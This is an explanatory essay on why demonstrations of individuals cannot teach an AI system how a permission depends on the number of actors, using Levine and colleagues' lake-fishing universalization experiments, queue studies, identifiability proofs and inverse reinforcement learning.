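# Why demonstrations by individuals cannot show how a permission depends on the number of people acting

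## What does it mean for a permission to depend on how many people act?

Some acts are harmless when a few people do them but very harmful when many do, such as cutting flowers from the bushes in a public park or skipping an election. Critics of such acts often ask "What if everybody did that?", and philosophers from Kant to R. M. Hare and Marcus Singer built moral theories around versions of that question. Builders of some AI systems now face a narrower question, because these systems learn how to behave from records of what individual people do. A record of one person looks much the same however many others are doing the same thing elsewhere, so it is far from obvious that such records can teach a system how many people can do something before it stops being permissible.

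Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) give a simple example of this structure in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*. Twenty vacationers fish in a lake at a pace the stock can sustain. Then a new hook comes out that lets each of them catch many more fish. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three of them use it, but the whole fish population collapses by the end of the summer if more than seven do. The harm sets in somewhere between those numbers. One of the vacationers, John, would like to use the hook. He has spoken to all the others and knows that none of them will.

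A cast with the new hook looks the same whether the person casting is its first user or its fifteenth. Suppose an AI system learns what people may do on this lake by watching them, and no more than two of them ever use the hook in the same summer. Its observations fit both the rule "anyone may use the hook" and the rule "anyone may use the hook while fewer than three people do". The rules differ only at higher counts, which occur when an operator runs thousands of copies of the system and sends them all fishing. The observations therefore don't show which rule applies in the conditions under which the copies will act.

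### What "how many" can refer to

The argument depends on distinguishing several quantities that "population size" can loosely refer to. The *actor count*, n, is the number of agents who perform a given act in a given setting. The *population size*, N, is the number who could perform it, whether or not they do. The *rate per actor*, r, is how often each actor performs it in some period. The *aggregate load*, n × r, is the total amount of the activity in that period. If John goes ahead, his lake has N = 20 and n = 1.

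Spam shows that n can vary while N and the load stay the same. Suppose a mail service has a million account holders, and 10,000 unwanted advertisements are sent through it in one day. One account may have sent all of them, or 10,000 accounts may have sent one each. In both cases N is a million and the load is 10,000, so the recipients have the same number of advertisements to delete. But n is 1 in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

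The two cases look different in a single sender's record. The lone spammer's record shows 10,000 messages in a day, which no ordinary correspondent sends. In the other case, every record shows one message, which is normal. One actor's record can therefore reveal an excessive rate but not an excessive number of actors. This is why the argument concerns n, the number of actors, even where the damage depends on the load.

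The damage to the lake depends on the total amount of fishing, no matter who does it. The limits in the story can be given as numbers of people only because the story assumes that everyone using the hook fishes about equally hard. If the stock can bear 14 hook-days a week, then two people can fish with the hook every day, or seven people can fish with it two days each. A lake that tolerates a load of L hook-days a week can take L/r users who each fish r days a week, so the safe number of users falls as each one fishes more. Software that works through the night increases both the number of users and the amount each one fishes.

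Population size also differs from the actor count because most people who could do a thing don't want to. Levine and colleagues use the example of dentistry. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but nobody thinks it wrong to be one, because few people want the job. They therefore also count the *interested parties*, the people who would perform the act if they felt morally free to do so. They tell John's story in two versions. In one, none of the other 19 vacationers is interested in the new hook. In the other, all 19 would like to use it but hold back because they worry about the fish. The population size N is 20 and the actor count n is 1 in both versions, but counting John, there is one interested party in the first and there are 20 in the second.

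John's permission could depend on how many people use the hook or on how many are interested in using it. If it depends on how many use it, he may use the hook in both versions, since one user harms nobody. *Universalization* means judging an act by what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. By that standard, the permission depends on how many people are interested, so John does wrong in the second version even though the fish are safe. Some of the people Levine and colleagues questioned judged this way, and many did not. A *scale-dependent permission* holds at some actor counts and fails at others. Someone who universalizes can accept that definition, but for them the relevant count is the number of people who would act if everyone were permitted to, which is 1 in the first version and 20 in the second.

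### Three shapes of total utility

Whether numbers matter in this way depends on how the harm builds up. Levine and colleagues describe this with a function U(n), which gives the total utility (the sum of everyone's gains and losses) when n people perform the act. They distinguish three kinds of social dilemma by the function's shape.

Overfishing is an example of a *threshold problem*, in which a few actors harm nobody but more than some number harm everyone. U(n) stays high while n is small, falls within a middle band, and stays low once n is large. In an *aggregation problem*, U(n) falls by roughly the same amount with every additional actor. Littering and armed robbery are examples. In a *coordination problem*, U(n) is highest at the two ends, where everybody does the same thing. The standard example is choosing which side of the road to drive on.

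Some invented figures for groups of 20 make the shapes easier to compare. On the lake, each user of the hook gains 1 as long as the stock holds, and a collapse leaves each of the 20 fishers worse off by 10. Each litterer drops one piece of litter, which leaves the public worse off by 1. On the road, n of the 20 drivers keep left and the others keep right. Each pairing of a left-hand driver with a right-hand driver lowers U by 1, so U(n) = −n(20 − n).

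| Actor count n | U(n), threshold (users of the hook) | U(n), aggregation (litterers) | U(n), coordination (drivers on the left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −19 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | −36 |
| 10 | −200 | −10 | −100 |
| 20 | −200 | −20 | 0 |

A single act is harmless if U(1) ≥ U(0), and the general practice is harmful if U(N) < U(0). Only the hook meets both conditions. With litter, the total falls with every piece, including the first, and an observer who knows how much harm one piece does can multiply to find the harm done by 20. The road has the opposite pattern to the lake: a lone driver on the left is dangerous, but 20 drivers on the left are as safe as none. "What if everybody did that?" is a poor objection to robbery or to driving on the wrong side because the first robbery already has a victim and the first wrong-way driver already endangers everyone else.

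Any curve that meets both conditions must fall somewhere between one actor and N. In the idealized threshold shape, the whole fall happens inside one band, and the curve is flat or nearly flat elsewhere. Real fisheries will be less tidy, but the flat stretches still matter because the most natural way to check an act, asking what difference it makes, fails there. One more user makes things worse only inside the band. Below it the stock can sustain the extra fishing, and above it the fish are already gone, so the fifteenth user does no more damage than the first. An inspector who judged each cast by its own consequences would therefore clear both users.

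Permission to drive on the left also depends on how many people do it. It is forbidden to a lone driver in France and compulsory in Britain. But both cases occur in practice, so recordings of drivers from the two countries would show the contrast, and a driver can tell fairly reliably from the oncoming traffic which rule applies. At the lake, neither the contrast nor such a cue is available as long as only one or two people ever use the hook.

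### Learning from demonstrations

A *demonstration* is a recording of someone acting in a situation, used as a training example. *Imitation learning* uses a collection of demonstrations to train a *policy*, a rule that takes a situation as input and outputs an action. Each demonstration can be written as a pair (s, a), where s is what the recording captured of the situation and a is what the person did. In the simplest form of training, a program feeds s to the policy, compares the output with a, and adjusts the policy to make a more probable for that s. The program does this for every pair in the collection, usually many times.

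This procedure contains no explicit norm. The pairs include neither a label marking an act as permissible nor the demonstrator's reason for choosing it. If the finished policy conforms to a norm, that is because the demonstrators followed it and the recordings distinguish the situations in which they acted.

Suppose a camera films John and one other user of the hook over a summer. The situation s might include the weather, the time of day, the boat and the contents of the tackle box, and the action a is a cast with the new hook. The actor count may be missing from s, since a camera pointed at one boat does not show what happens across the water. An engineer could add a field for the current number of users, but this would achieve little because its value would be 1 or 2 in every recording. The *observed range*, meaning the actor counts that occur in the data a system learns from, would still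 not go above two.

Levine and colleagues raise a related puzzle at the end of their paper. If John uses the new hook on July 17, the rule behind his act might be that everybody may use it, that everybody named John may, or that everybody may on July 17. More recordings quickly rule out the last two, because names and dates vary between recordings. For example, Mary uses the hook, or John uses it again on the 18th. But the number of people acting on the filmed lake never rises above two, and a short proof shows that no number of further recordings within that range can distinguish the rule with a limit from the rule without one.

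The largest number of people observed acting differs from one act to another. People have emptied many real fisheries, and recordings of those would include the large numbers of people fishing and the results. The argument applies to acts that only small numbers of people have done so far, whether because few wanted to, the work was tedious, or custom discouraged it.

### How many copies run at once

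Those limits may not hold for software. A trained policy is a file, and its owner can run as many copies as the hardware allows. Copies of one policy also tend to make the same choices in similar situations. Letting everyone practice dentistry is harmless because people's inclinations differ, but if one copy of a policy would use the hook when free to do so, most of the others probably would too. The number of copies that would use it then grows roughly with the total number of copies.

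Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has given some idea of how many AI agents can act at once. An agent here is a program in which an AI model carries out a task over many steps. Anthropic's September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, proposes figures that AI developers could publish about their own use of AI, including how well they oversee their agents. Soni's Reuters article, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports from the post that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the same number.

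The figure of 30,000 covers one platform inside one company, and neither news report says that all the agents ran the same model, so it is not strictly a count of copies. It is also the size of the whole population. The number of agents doing any particular act will be smaller, perhaps much smaller, because the agents work on different tasks. But if one agent in a thousand did the same thing at the same time, n would be 30, and on the lake eight users are enough to make the collapse certain.

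The rate per actor is also high. Soni reports that the agents made more than a billion decisions in August. If all of them came from the 30,000 agents running on that platform, each agent averaged over 33,000 decisions that month, or more than a thousand a day.

According to Soni, Anthropic screens every action before an agent carries it out. A screen that assessed each action on its own would have the same limitation as the camera by the lake. It could stop a harmful act, but it would have no basis for stopping a harmless one that 29 other agents were also performing. Anthropic appears to be aware of this kind of problem. Mint reports that it designed its monitoring to catch both immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, which requires records of more than one agent at a time.

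## Do people's moral judgments really depend on the number?

The argument so far assumes that people judge an act differently when more people are involved. If they judged each act on its own, the rule to be learned would have no limit, and a system that watched one person at a time would miss nothing. Levine and colleagues tested this assumption on the lake and several similar settings, and found that a sizeable minority of people do take numbers into account. But those people respond to how many would like to act, rather than how many do. In all the moral questions about the lake, only John uses the hook.

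### Five ways to judge John

Levine and colleagues wrote down five models of how someone might decide whether John may use the new hook. In the universalization model, a person compares two imagined summers. In one, everybody feels bound not to use the hook, so nobody does. In the other, everybody feels free to use it, so all the interested parties do. If nᵢ is the number of interested parties, the probability that the person calls John's act acceptable is

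P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + eˣ), where x = τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β.

The parameter τ sets how strongly a difference in utility affects the answer, and β sets how lenient people are when there is no difference.

The invented figures for the lake show how the formula behaves when τ = 0.02 and β = −1. If John is the only interested party, U(0) − U(1) is −1, so x is −1.02 and P is 0.73. If all 20 vacationers are interested, U(0) − U(20) is 200, so x is 3 and P drops to 0.05.

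The formula uses nᵢ instead of the whole population N because not everyone who is free to do something wants to do it, as with dentistry. Levine and colleagues propose that people universalize the freedom to do something rather than the act itself. At a fishery that can sustain seven users of the hook, the result of this test depends on how many people want to use it. If three do, letting everyone use it if they want harms nobody, and all three may go ahead. If ten do, the same permission would lead to the fishery's collapse, so using the hook is wrong for each of the ten, including the first.

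The other four models use different information. Someone who judges by outcomes compares the lake as it is, with nₐ people already using the hook, to the lake after John joins in, or U(nₐ) to U(nₐ + 1). Nobody else uses the hook, so with the same τ and β the answer is 0.73 however many people are interested. A pessimist assumes that everyone who is interested will end up using the hook, and asks whether adding John would cause the stock to collapse. It wouldn't if nobody else were interested, or if 19 others were, since the fish would then die out without his help. The pessimist therefore objects only when the number interested is in the range over which the stock collapses. The rule model considers only whether a rule forbids the hook, and the norm model considers only how much of the community thinks using it is wrong.

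Two of the experiments distinguish between these models. One changed how many people were interested, and the other changed whether the fish population could collapse.

| Model | What the person considers | Effect of raising the others interested from 0 to 19 | Effect of removing the risk of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalization | U(0) against U(nᵢ) | Less acceptable | More acceptable |
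| Outcome | U(nₐ) against U(nₐ + 1) | None | None |
| Pessimistic outcome | U(nᵢ) against U(nᵢ + 1) | None | None |
| Rule | Whether a rule forbids the act | None | None |
| Norm | Share of people who think it wrong | Less acceptable, if holding back looks like disapproval | None |
| *Participants who called the act acceptable* | | *From 76% to 44%* | *From 51% to 93%* |

### What participants answered

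Levine and colleagues first tested whether people accept this kind of reasoning. Participants read 12 short stories about wrongdoing and said which of four explanations convinced them. For the threshold problems, they endorsed "because if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" in 77% of responses. In 32% they endorsed unfairness, in 20% harm to someone, and in 9% the complaint that the person could have helped more people.

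This is fairly weak evidence by itself. The stories presented the acts as wrong, and the researchers supplied the reasons. People also accepted "if everyone did that" as a reason in 52% of responses about plain harm, such as hitting someone, though it does very little to explain why such acts are wrong.

In the lake study, 608 participants each read one of the two versions of John's story and judged whether his act was acceptable. Either none or all of the other 19 vacationers were interested in the hook, and no rule forbade using it in either version. Of those who read the low-interest version, 76% called his act acceptable, compared with 44% of those who read the high-interest version. Stories about picking mushrooms, hunting birds, trapping rabbits and gathering clams gave similar results.

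That does not rule out the norm model, because 19 people who want a hook and refuse to use it may look like a community that disapproves of it. The next experiment had 250 participants. In both versions of its story, all 20 vacationers were interested in the hook, but the 19 besides John were committed to traditional fishing and knew nothing of any danger to the fish. When participants read that the stock would collapse if more than five people used the hook, 51% called John's act acceptable. When they read that no number of users could hurt the fish, 93% did. A person who only counted disapproving neighbours would have answered the same way in both cases.

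A simpler complaint, that John takes advantage of the others' restraint, would fit both results nearly as well. The others give nothing up if they don't want the hook, and their restraint protects nothing if no number of users could hurt the fish. John profits from fish that others have left in the water only in the versions that people judged more harshly. When Levine and colleagues asked a separate group why the act was wrong in the high-interest version, 86% accepted "if everyone did that", but 56% also accepted unfairness. Which complaint people have in mind matters little for the argument about learning, since both depend on how many others would like to act.

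It is more important that Levine and colleagues excluded 394 of the 1,000 people they recruited for the first lake experiment, and 181 of 431 for the second, for failing control questions. These questions tested, among other things, whether participants believed that nobody else would use the hook. The percentages therefore describe people who could accept what the story said John knew. Outside an experiment, many people would suspect that others will follow John's example, which is an ordinary worry about outcomes.

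Another experiment tested whose losses count. Some philosophers in the Kantian tradition hold that an act is wrong if it would defeat its own purpose once everyone did it. The fishing scenario fits that view, because John wants more fish and would get none if everyone used the hook. Levine and colleagues therefore wrote a version in which John runs a tour boat and uses a new motor oil. The oil raises his profits however many people use it, so universal use wouldn't defeat his purpose, but if the fishermen use it too, the fish die and the fishermen lose their catch. Participants still called his act acceptable less often when the fishermen were interested in the oil (42%) than when they weren't (71%), about the same gap as in the fishing version. They were counting everyone's losses, which can't be seen in John's profits alone.

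### Most people's answers do not change

Levine and colleagues asked the same people about the lake six times, because comparing separate groups of readers doesn't show how many individuals change their minds. The number of other vacationers interested was 0, 2, 7, 8, 13 or 19. Some participants read that up to four users would do no damage and seven would wipe out the fish. For the rest, the figures were ten and thirteen. Approval fell fastest where the number of interested vacationers crossed the threshold each group had read about, as the universalization model predicts.

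But only 27% of participants gave answers that changed with the number. Another 55% found John's act acceptable every time, and 18% never did. Participants could easily have changed their answers, because only the number of interested people differed between questions. As in the earlier experiments, many recruits (350 of 700) failed the control questions, so these shares may not hold for the general public.

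Some of the 18% may judge by outcomes but be more pessimistic about the lake. When Levine and colleagues asked a new group what different numbers of users would do to the fishermen, 14.6% thought that even a single user would leave them worse off. The group's average estimates sloped gently downward on both sides of the threshold, where the idealized curve is flat. Using those estimates in the universalization model somewhat improved its fit to the moral judgments, lowering its score on a standard measure from 621 to 609 (lower is better). Levine and colleagues fitted the model only to the 27% whose answers varied. That selection did not guarantee a good fit, because those people's answers could have changed at any number, but they mostly changed around the threshold.

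The same effect was weaker in children. Levine and colleagues told 191 children aged 4 to 11 about Jimmy, who wants a rock from a path for his collection. In one story nobody else wants a rock. In the other all the children want one, but they leave the rocks alone to keep the path intact. In their answers to the first story they heard, children were more likely to approve when only Jimmy was interested. Yet 79% of those who heard both stories gave the same answer to each, while about 14% switched in the expected direction and 6% in the opposite one. MIT News' *How we make moral decisions* reports that most of the children thought taking a rock was wrong if everyone wanted one and permissible if only one child did, which makes the switch sound much more common than it was. It also reports that the children could not explain their judgments.

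### Leaving a queue

In the lake scenario, participants read exactly how many users it would take to destroy the fish. People rarely know this, so *When it is not out of line to get out of line* (Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they can work out the consequences themselves. The study used 39 clips of a simple video game in which eight characters line up to fetch water. In every clip one character leaves the line and heads straight for the water, but the map changes. Some maps have several ponds in open country, and others have a single well at the end of a narrow path. One group of 49 participants rated how acceptable the character's behaviour was. Another group of 50 rated how much better or worse off everyone would be if they all felt free to leave the line.

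Kwon and colleagues also simulated what would happen if everyone felt free to leave. Each simulated character repeatedly planned the shortest route to the water and treated the others as obstacles. On open maps the characters spread out and everyone got water quickly, but on cramped maps they blocked each other. The simulated results correlated at 0.84 with the second group's estimates, so people could judge roughly what would happen without being told.

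The moral ratings followed both the real results and these imagined ones. On one map, a character slips into a narrow path ahead of the others. This slightly improves the total outcome and does very little harm, but in the simulation everyone does badly when all eight try it, and participants judged it wrong. Across all 39 maps, a statistical model that combined the simulated result with four measures of what actually happened correlated at 0.89 with the moral ratings. Without the simulated result, the correlation was 0.84. Leaving out the number of places others lost in the order lowered the correlation slightly more, so universalization was one consideration among several.

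Kwon and colleagues found that universalization helped to predict the judgments of 64% of participants. This figure measures something different from the 27% in the lake case. To count towards the 64%, a participant's ratings only had to lean detectably towards what the simulation showed, whereas participants in the lake case had to change a yes-or-no answer.

The number of people also never changed. In every clip, eight characters were waiting and one left. The clips varied in how badly things would go if all eight left. The cause of the trouble, such as a narrow path, was visible on screen, so a system could learn the difference by watching people leave the line on open maps and stay in it on cramped ones. In the lake example, the two versions of John's story contain no such clue.

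There is similar evidence from everyday queues. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, asked 301 people about 25 reasons for cutting in line, such as a customer at a deli who has dropped his spoon and needs another. Participants also rated how the act would affect various people in the line, and what would happen if everyone in the same situation cut in. Answers to that last question correlated most strongly with the moral judgments. The correlation doesn't show which came first, since someone who already disapproves may imagine worse results. The question also specifies that "everyone" means everyone in the same situation, which the lake story leaves out. Few customers drop their spoons, but nearly everyone in the line wants a sandwich, so a learner would have to know which description of the act people have in mind before it could count the people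 it applies to.

### Later tests and a rival account

Most of this evidence comes from English speakers in the United States. *How universal is universalization?*, a preprint, tested 2,652 people in 20 countries with a video game that required no particular language, and found that universalization played an important part in judgments of rule-breaking in every country. Economists have studied a related form of reasoning in laboratory games, and *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) cites four successful tests, the latest two from 2024. It is less clear how people universalize. Imagining a queue without its rule is hard because everyone in it would be planning around everyone else, so *How do People Universalize?* compares models in which people limit their mental effort.

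A rival explanation is "virtual bargaining", in which people ask what everyone affected would agree to if they could negotiate. Le Pargneux (2025) reviews evidence for it in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*. In one experiment he describes, a stranger offers someone a large sum, such as a million dollars, to paint a neighbour's house blue without permission. Many participants approved of accepting if the money would be enough to compensate the neighbour. In a follow-up, about a third of participants always reasoned this way, a third always stuck to the rule about property, and a third switched according to the stakes. Levine and colleagues accept that people who seem to universalize may really be imagining a bargain, and that their experiments can't distinguish between the two.

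The two accounts could lead to different rules on the lake. If everyone wants to use the hook, universalizing permission to use it ends in collapse, so nobody may use it. But 20 people negotiating might well agree to take turns, with two people using it at a time. A system would then have to learn the number in that quota. Le Pargneux describes research on this family of theories as still in its infancy.

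### What there is for a system to learn

In both versions of the story, only John uses the hook, so films of the two summers could look exactly the same, even if each were labeled with the number of people acting. Yet readers approve of his using it much more often in one version than in the other, because of what the other 19 people would like to do.

Watching people who hold back doesn't show why they do. A fisherman who has no use for the hook and one who wants it but worries about the fish both leave it in the shop. If every vacationer universalized, nobody would use the hook even on the lake where everybody wanted it. The recordings used to train a system would then show an unused hook, just as they would on a lake where nobody cared.

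It is also unclear whose judgment the system should learn. A system trained to match the average answer would learn that John's act becomes somewhat less acceptable as more people take an interest. But 73% of participants thought the number interested made no difference, and they disagreed about whether the act was acceptable. The law has made this disagreement less important for many familiar threshold problems. Levine told MIT News that society doesn't rely on passengers to ask what would happen if nobody paid the fare, because riding without paying is illegal. But no such law covers a new hook or many of the things that software can suddenly do in large numbers.

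The 55% who always approved may still think the number of people acting matters. Nobody asked them about a lake where five people were already using the hook. Someone who approves of John because one user does no damage would presumably object to a user who pushes the stock into collapse, so their judgment depends on how many people are using the hook.

The disagreement over John matters less when one operator controls all the actors. John decides only for himself, so a person who judges by outcomes can approve of what he does. But an operator who sends a thousand copies of a system to the lake destroys the fish with a single decision, so people who universalize and people who judge by outcomes both have reason to object.

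## Why can more demonstrations not settle the question?

To avoid destroying the fish stock, an operator with a thousand copies needs to know roughly how many users of the hook it can support, and recordings of one or two users don't contain that number. Adding data, the usual remedy when a learning system gets something wrong, doesn't help if the new recordings show the same numbers of users as the old ones.

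### The proof

Let g(a, s, n) equal 1 if act a is permissible in situation s when n people perform it, and 0 if it is wrong. Recordings show what people did, not whether it was permissible, so a learner needs an assumption that connects behaviour to g. Assume that the probability of a person performing a depends on s and g(a, s, n). This allows people to break rules often or rarely, and requires only that their behaviour at one count not depend on what would be permissible at another.

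Now suppose that every recording comes from a single count, n₀, and take two rules, g and h, that agree at n₀ and disagree somewhere else. Each recording is exactly as probable under g as under h, because only the rule's value at n₀ affects it. The *likelihood* of a rule is the probability of the whole collection of recordings if that rule is the true one. For independent recordings it is the product of their separate probabilities, so g and h have the same likelihood too. Bayes' theorem then gives the odds between the two rules after the learner has taken the recordings into account:

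P(g | data) / P(h | data) = [P(data | g) / P(data | h)] × [P(g) / P(h)]

The likelihood ratio, the term in the first pair of brackets, is 1 for any number of recordings, so the recordings do not change the odds.

In statistical terms, the rule's value at other counts is not *identifiable*. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in the New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics entry *identification*, call two versions of a model observationally equivalent if they give almost every possible observation the same probability. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in all observationally equivalent versions. Since g and h are observationally equivalent when everyone acts at n₀, no quantity that differs between them is identifiable. Recordings from several counts rule out more versions, because g and h must then match over the whole observed range, but they can still differ freely outside it.

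### Even odds on the lake

In this example, the learner initially considers two rules for the hook equally likely. Under "no limit", anyone may use it. Under "limit of seven", people may use it as long as no more than seven do. We assume vacationers use the hook on 60% of outings when it is permissible and on 5% when it is wrong.

The camera films a vacationer who would be the only user of the hook. Under both rules, she has a 0.6 probability of casting with it and a 0.4 probability of leaving it in the box, so the odds between the rules are still even after one recording or a million.

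The learner can still use the recordings to test a third rule, that nobody may ever use the hook. Under this ban a cast has a probability of 0.05, so each recorded cast cuts the odds of the ban by a factor of 12, and three casts cut them by a factor of 1,728. A single recording of someone deciding whether to become the eighth user would also help, and would reveal more about the limit than a million recordings made at counts where the limit and no-limit rules agree. If she casts, the odds move to 12 to 1 in favour of no limit. If she refrains, they move to about 2.4 to 1 in favour of the limit.

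The assumption about behaviour could fail. A vacationer who counts the hooks on the jetty before she casts is acting as if there were a limit, and a recording of this would give the learner some evidence of one. People who universalize don't fit the assumption either, since they may hold back even when they would be the only user. But their choice depends on how many people are interested in the hook, so the proof works for them with that number in place of n. If every recording comes from a lake with the same number of interested people, the learner cannot tell how their rule depends on that number.

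### The learner's preferences decide

If the recordings don't determine what a trained system will do at a count of 1,000, something else must. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) consider a learner that works out people's goals in one environment and applies them in another. They find that if the situations it can reach are very different in the two, no guarantees are possible and the result depends mostly on the learner's *inductive bias*, the preferences built into the learning method.

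Learners are often biased towards simple rules. Suppose a learner halves a rule's starting probability for each extra bit it takes to write down, and that the clause "while no more than seven people do" takes ten bits. The rule without that clause then starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 in its favour, and the odds are the same after a million recordings. Someone who tested the finished system would find it very confident that the hook has no limit, and might reasonably but wrongly suppose that the recordings were the reason.

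Built-in preferences can also produce rules that nobody would propose. Suppose an engineer adds the actor count to the recordings and trains a program that scores the hook as b + v × n, where n is the count, b and v are numbers that training adjusts, and a positive score means "use it". The count is 1 in every recording, so training can determine only the sum b + v. If the sum has to be 2, one solution is b = 2 and v = 0, which sets no limit. Another is b = 2.3 and v = −0.3, which makes the score positive up to seven users and negative from eight, matching the limit of seven. The most common training method, gradient descent, changes b and v by equal amounts at every step here, because they have equal effects on the score when n is 1. If both start at zero, they end at b = 1 and v = 1. The program then rates the hook as more acceptable the more people use it, with a score of 1,001 for a thousand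 users.

Without the extra field for the count, the policy receives the same input for John alone and for the thousandth copy, so it produces the same output. It cannot express a limit of seven, whatever the recordings contain. If the count did vary and influence people, its absence from the input would make it hidden context, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines as information that affects human feedback but is not given to the model.

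### What permission at one count implies about others

The learner can infer more if it assumes that extra actors never make a wrong act permissible. Then g can drop from 1 to 0 as n rises, but it cannot return to 1. If two people may use the hook, so may one, and if eight may not, neither may nine. But knowing that two may use it doesn't settle whether three may. *Monotone Treatment Response* (Manski, 1997) studies inferences of this kind in economics. A researcher sees how one person responded to one level of a treatment and asks which response curves pass through that point and never change direction. On that assumption, a patient who tolerates 10 milligrams of a drug should tolerate 5, but may or may not tolerate 20.

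On a lake with 20 vacationers, a rule can permit or forbid use at each count from 1 to 20, so there are 2²⁰ possible rules, about a million. Recordings that establish permission for one and two users leave 2¹⁸, or 262,144. If we assume that permission can only be lost as numbers grow, a rule is just a maximum number of users, from 0 to 20, and the same recordings leave 19 possible rules, with maximums from 2 to 20. The remaining rules differ only at counts above two, and there will be more than two copies.

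A learner that starts by giving those 21 maximums equal probability will even become more confident about larger numbers. Its probability that eight people may use the hook starts at 13/21, or 62%, rises to 13/19, or 68%, once the recordings have ruled out maximums of 0 and 1, and then stays there. Florens and Simoni (2021) explain in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* that, for any given value of the identified quantity, data never change the learner's probabilities for the unidentified one. Data can still change its overall probabilities for the unidentified quantity if its starting assumptions link the two. Here the assumptions link permission for eight to permission for two, and the rise of six percentage points comes from that link rather than from any information about fish.

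If an act is safe for some number of people, we can infer that it is safe for fewer only if everyone also acts at about the same rate. One copy that fishes every day puts more load on the lake than two vacationers who each fish two days a week, so recordings of the vacationers don't show that the copy's fishing is safe.

The assumption fails for coordination norms, such as which side of the road to drive on. A learner that saw all 20 drivers keep left, and assumed that fewer drivers may do the same, would conclude that one driver may keep left while the other 19 keep right. Similarly, if a thousand programs all switch to a new message format, they can still read each other's messages, but a program that switches alone can no longer communicate with the rest.

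The learner therefore has to know what kind of problem it faces before it can infer even that an act permitted for two users is also permitted for one. Recordings from a single count don't show which kind it is, because a threshold rule and a coordination rule can both permit the act at that count. Without knowing the kind of problem, the learner can't infer from permission at n₀ whether the act is permitted at any other count, higher or lower.

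### Not knowing the rule and not knowing the count

To decide whether to use the hook, a copy needs to know the rule g, which specifies how permission depends on the count, and n, the current count. Not knowing g is *rule ignorance*, and not knowing n is *count ignorance*.

A warden knows that the limit is seven but cannot see the far shore through the fog. She thinks it equally likely that five or twelve people are using the hook, so she assigns a probability of one half to the present fishing being permissible. A copy with a perfectly accurate display reading "12 users" would assign the same probability if it thought it equally likely that there was no limit or a limit of seven. The warden already knows the limit and needs clear weather to count the users, whereas the copy has the count and needs evidence that establishes the limit, such as a survey of the fish stock. The display would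 be enough for the copy only at a count such as five, when the fishing would be permissible under both rules.

Operators can often reduce count ignorance with fairly little effort, because they start the copies themselves and can log what each one does, although they would not see copies that belong to someone else. Feeding the live count into the policy does not solve the problem, however. The scoring program above would insert a reading of 1,000 into b + v × n, with a v that no recording ever tested.

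Knowing the rule is not enough either. A thousand copies might all have read in a book on fisheries that the lake can support seven users, but if each can see only its own boat, they could still all fish on the same morning.

### The same gap in medical research

Epidemiologists run into a similar problem when they estimate the effects of treatments from medical records. To compare treated with untreated patients of some kind, they need patients of that kind in both groups. This requirement is known as overlap or *positivity*. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, write it as

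Pr(A = a | Z = z) ≥ ε > 0,

which means that among people with characteristics z, each treatment a in the comparison must have at least some small probability ε.

The requirement can fail in two ways. In a deterministic failure, some people could not have had the treatment. A study of how pregnancy affects heart disease in the whole US population would fail this way, because many people cannot become pregnant. In a stochastic failure, people could have had the treatment, but by chance nobody in the sample did. Zivich and colleagues describe deterministic failure as a problem of identifiability and stochastic failure as a problem of estimability, meaning whether the data allow a stable estimate. A larger sample can help only with stochastic failure.

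The data may not show which kind of failure has occurred. Zivich and colleagues give an invented example in which all 15 people in one group were treated. If people in that group go untreated 1% of the time, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including an untreated person. If they never go untreated, no sample will include one. A researcher can tell which is the case only from background knowledge. Similarly, recordings in which no more than two people use the hook don't show whether a third user is rare or impossible.

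Actor count has many levels, so it is more like a dose than a yes-or-no treatment. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025) gives the corresponding condition for continuous treatments: every dose of interest must have some chance of occurring for every combination of characteristics in the population. Its examples of deterministic failure include treatments that are illegal for some people. Norms can have the same effect on the lake. If the vacationers respect a limit of seven, the rule that the learner is trying to find prevents the camera from ever filming an eighth user.

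On the lake, counts above two are missing in every kind of weather and for every kind of boat. This rules out some remedies for poor overlap, such as restricting the study to patients who could have had either treatment, because they need at least one group in which both treatments occur. Zivich and colleagues say that without such a group, researchers can identify only the "natural course", the average outcome under the treatments people already get. For the learner, the natural course corresponds to how people behave at the counts that already occur.

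Other remedies are to accept a range of possible answers, as in the inference from two users to one, or to assume the answer follows a particular mathematical form. Flexible machine learning doesn't remove the need for such assumptions. Zivich and colleagues applied a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, to their invented data. When each final branch of a tree had to contain at least ten people, the estimates were close to those of a simple statistical model. When the minimum was five, the method could estimate the probability of treatment in one group as zero, which made the effect impossible to calculate.

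### Ambiguous rewards

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers from observed behaviour a *reward function*, a set of scores that the behaviour would maximize. Ng and Russell, who formally introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), called its main difficulty "degeneracy", meaning that many different reward functions make the same observed behaviour optimal. A reward of zero for everything always fits, since no behaviour can then do better than any other. They suggested choosing the reward function that separates the observed behaviour most sharply from the alternatives, which is another preference that the learner brings to the data.

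The ambiguity is often harmless. Skalse and colleagues point out that it doesn't matter if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. By that test, the learner's ignorance about the hook is harmless if the operator never runs more than two copies at human rates, but dangerous if the operator runs a thousand.

Missing counts and ambiguous rewards are different problems. Rewards remain ambiguous even if the recordings cover every situation, because people can do the same things for different reasons. Someone who only wants to reproduce the behaviour can ignore those reasons. Missing counts are a problem even for imitation, because recordings of one or two users do not show what people would do as the eighth. Recording an eighth user would start to fill this gap, but more recordings of the same behaviour in the same environment would never distinguish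 between two reward functions that both make that behaviour optimal.

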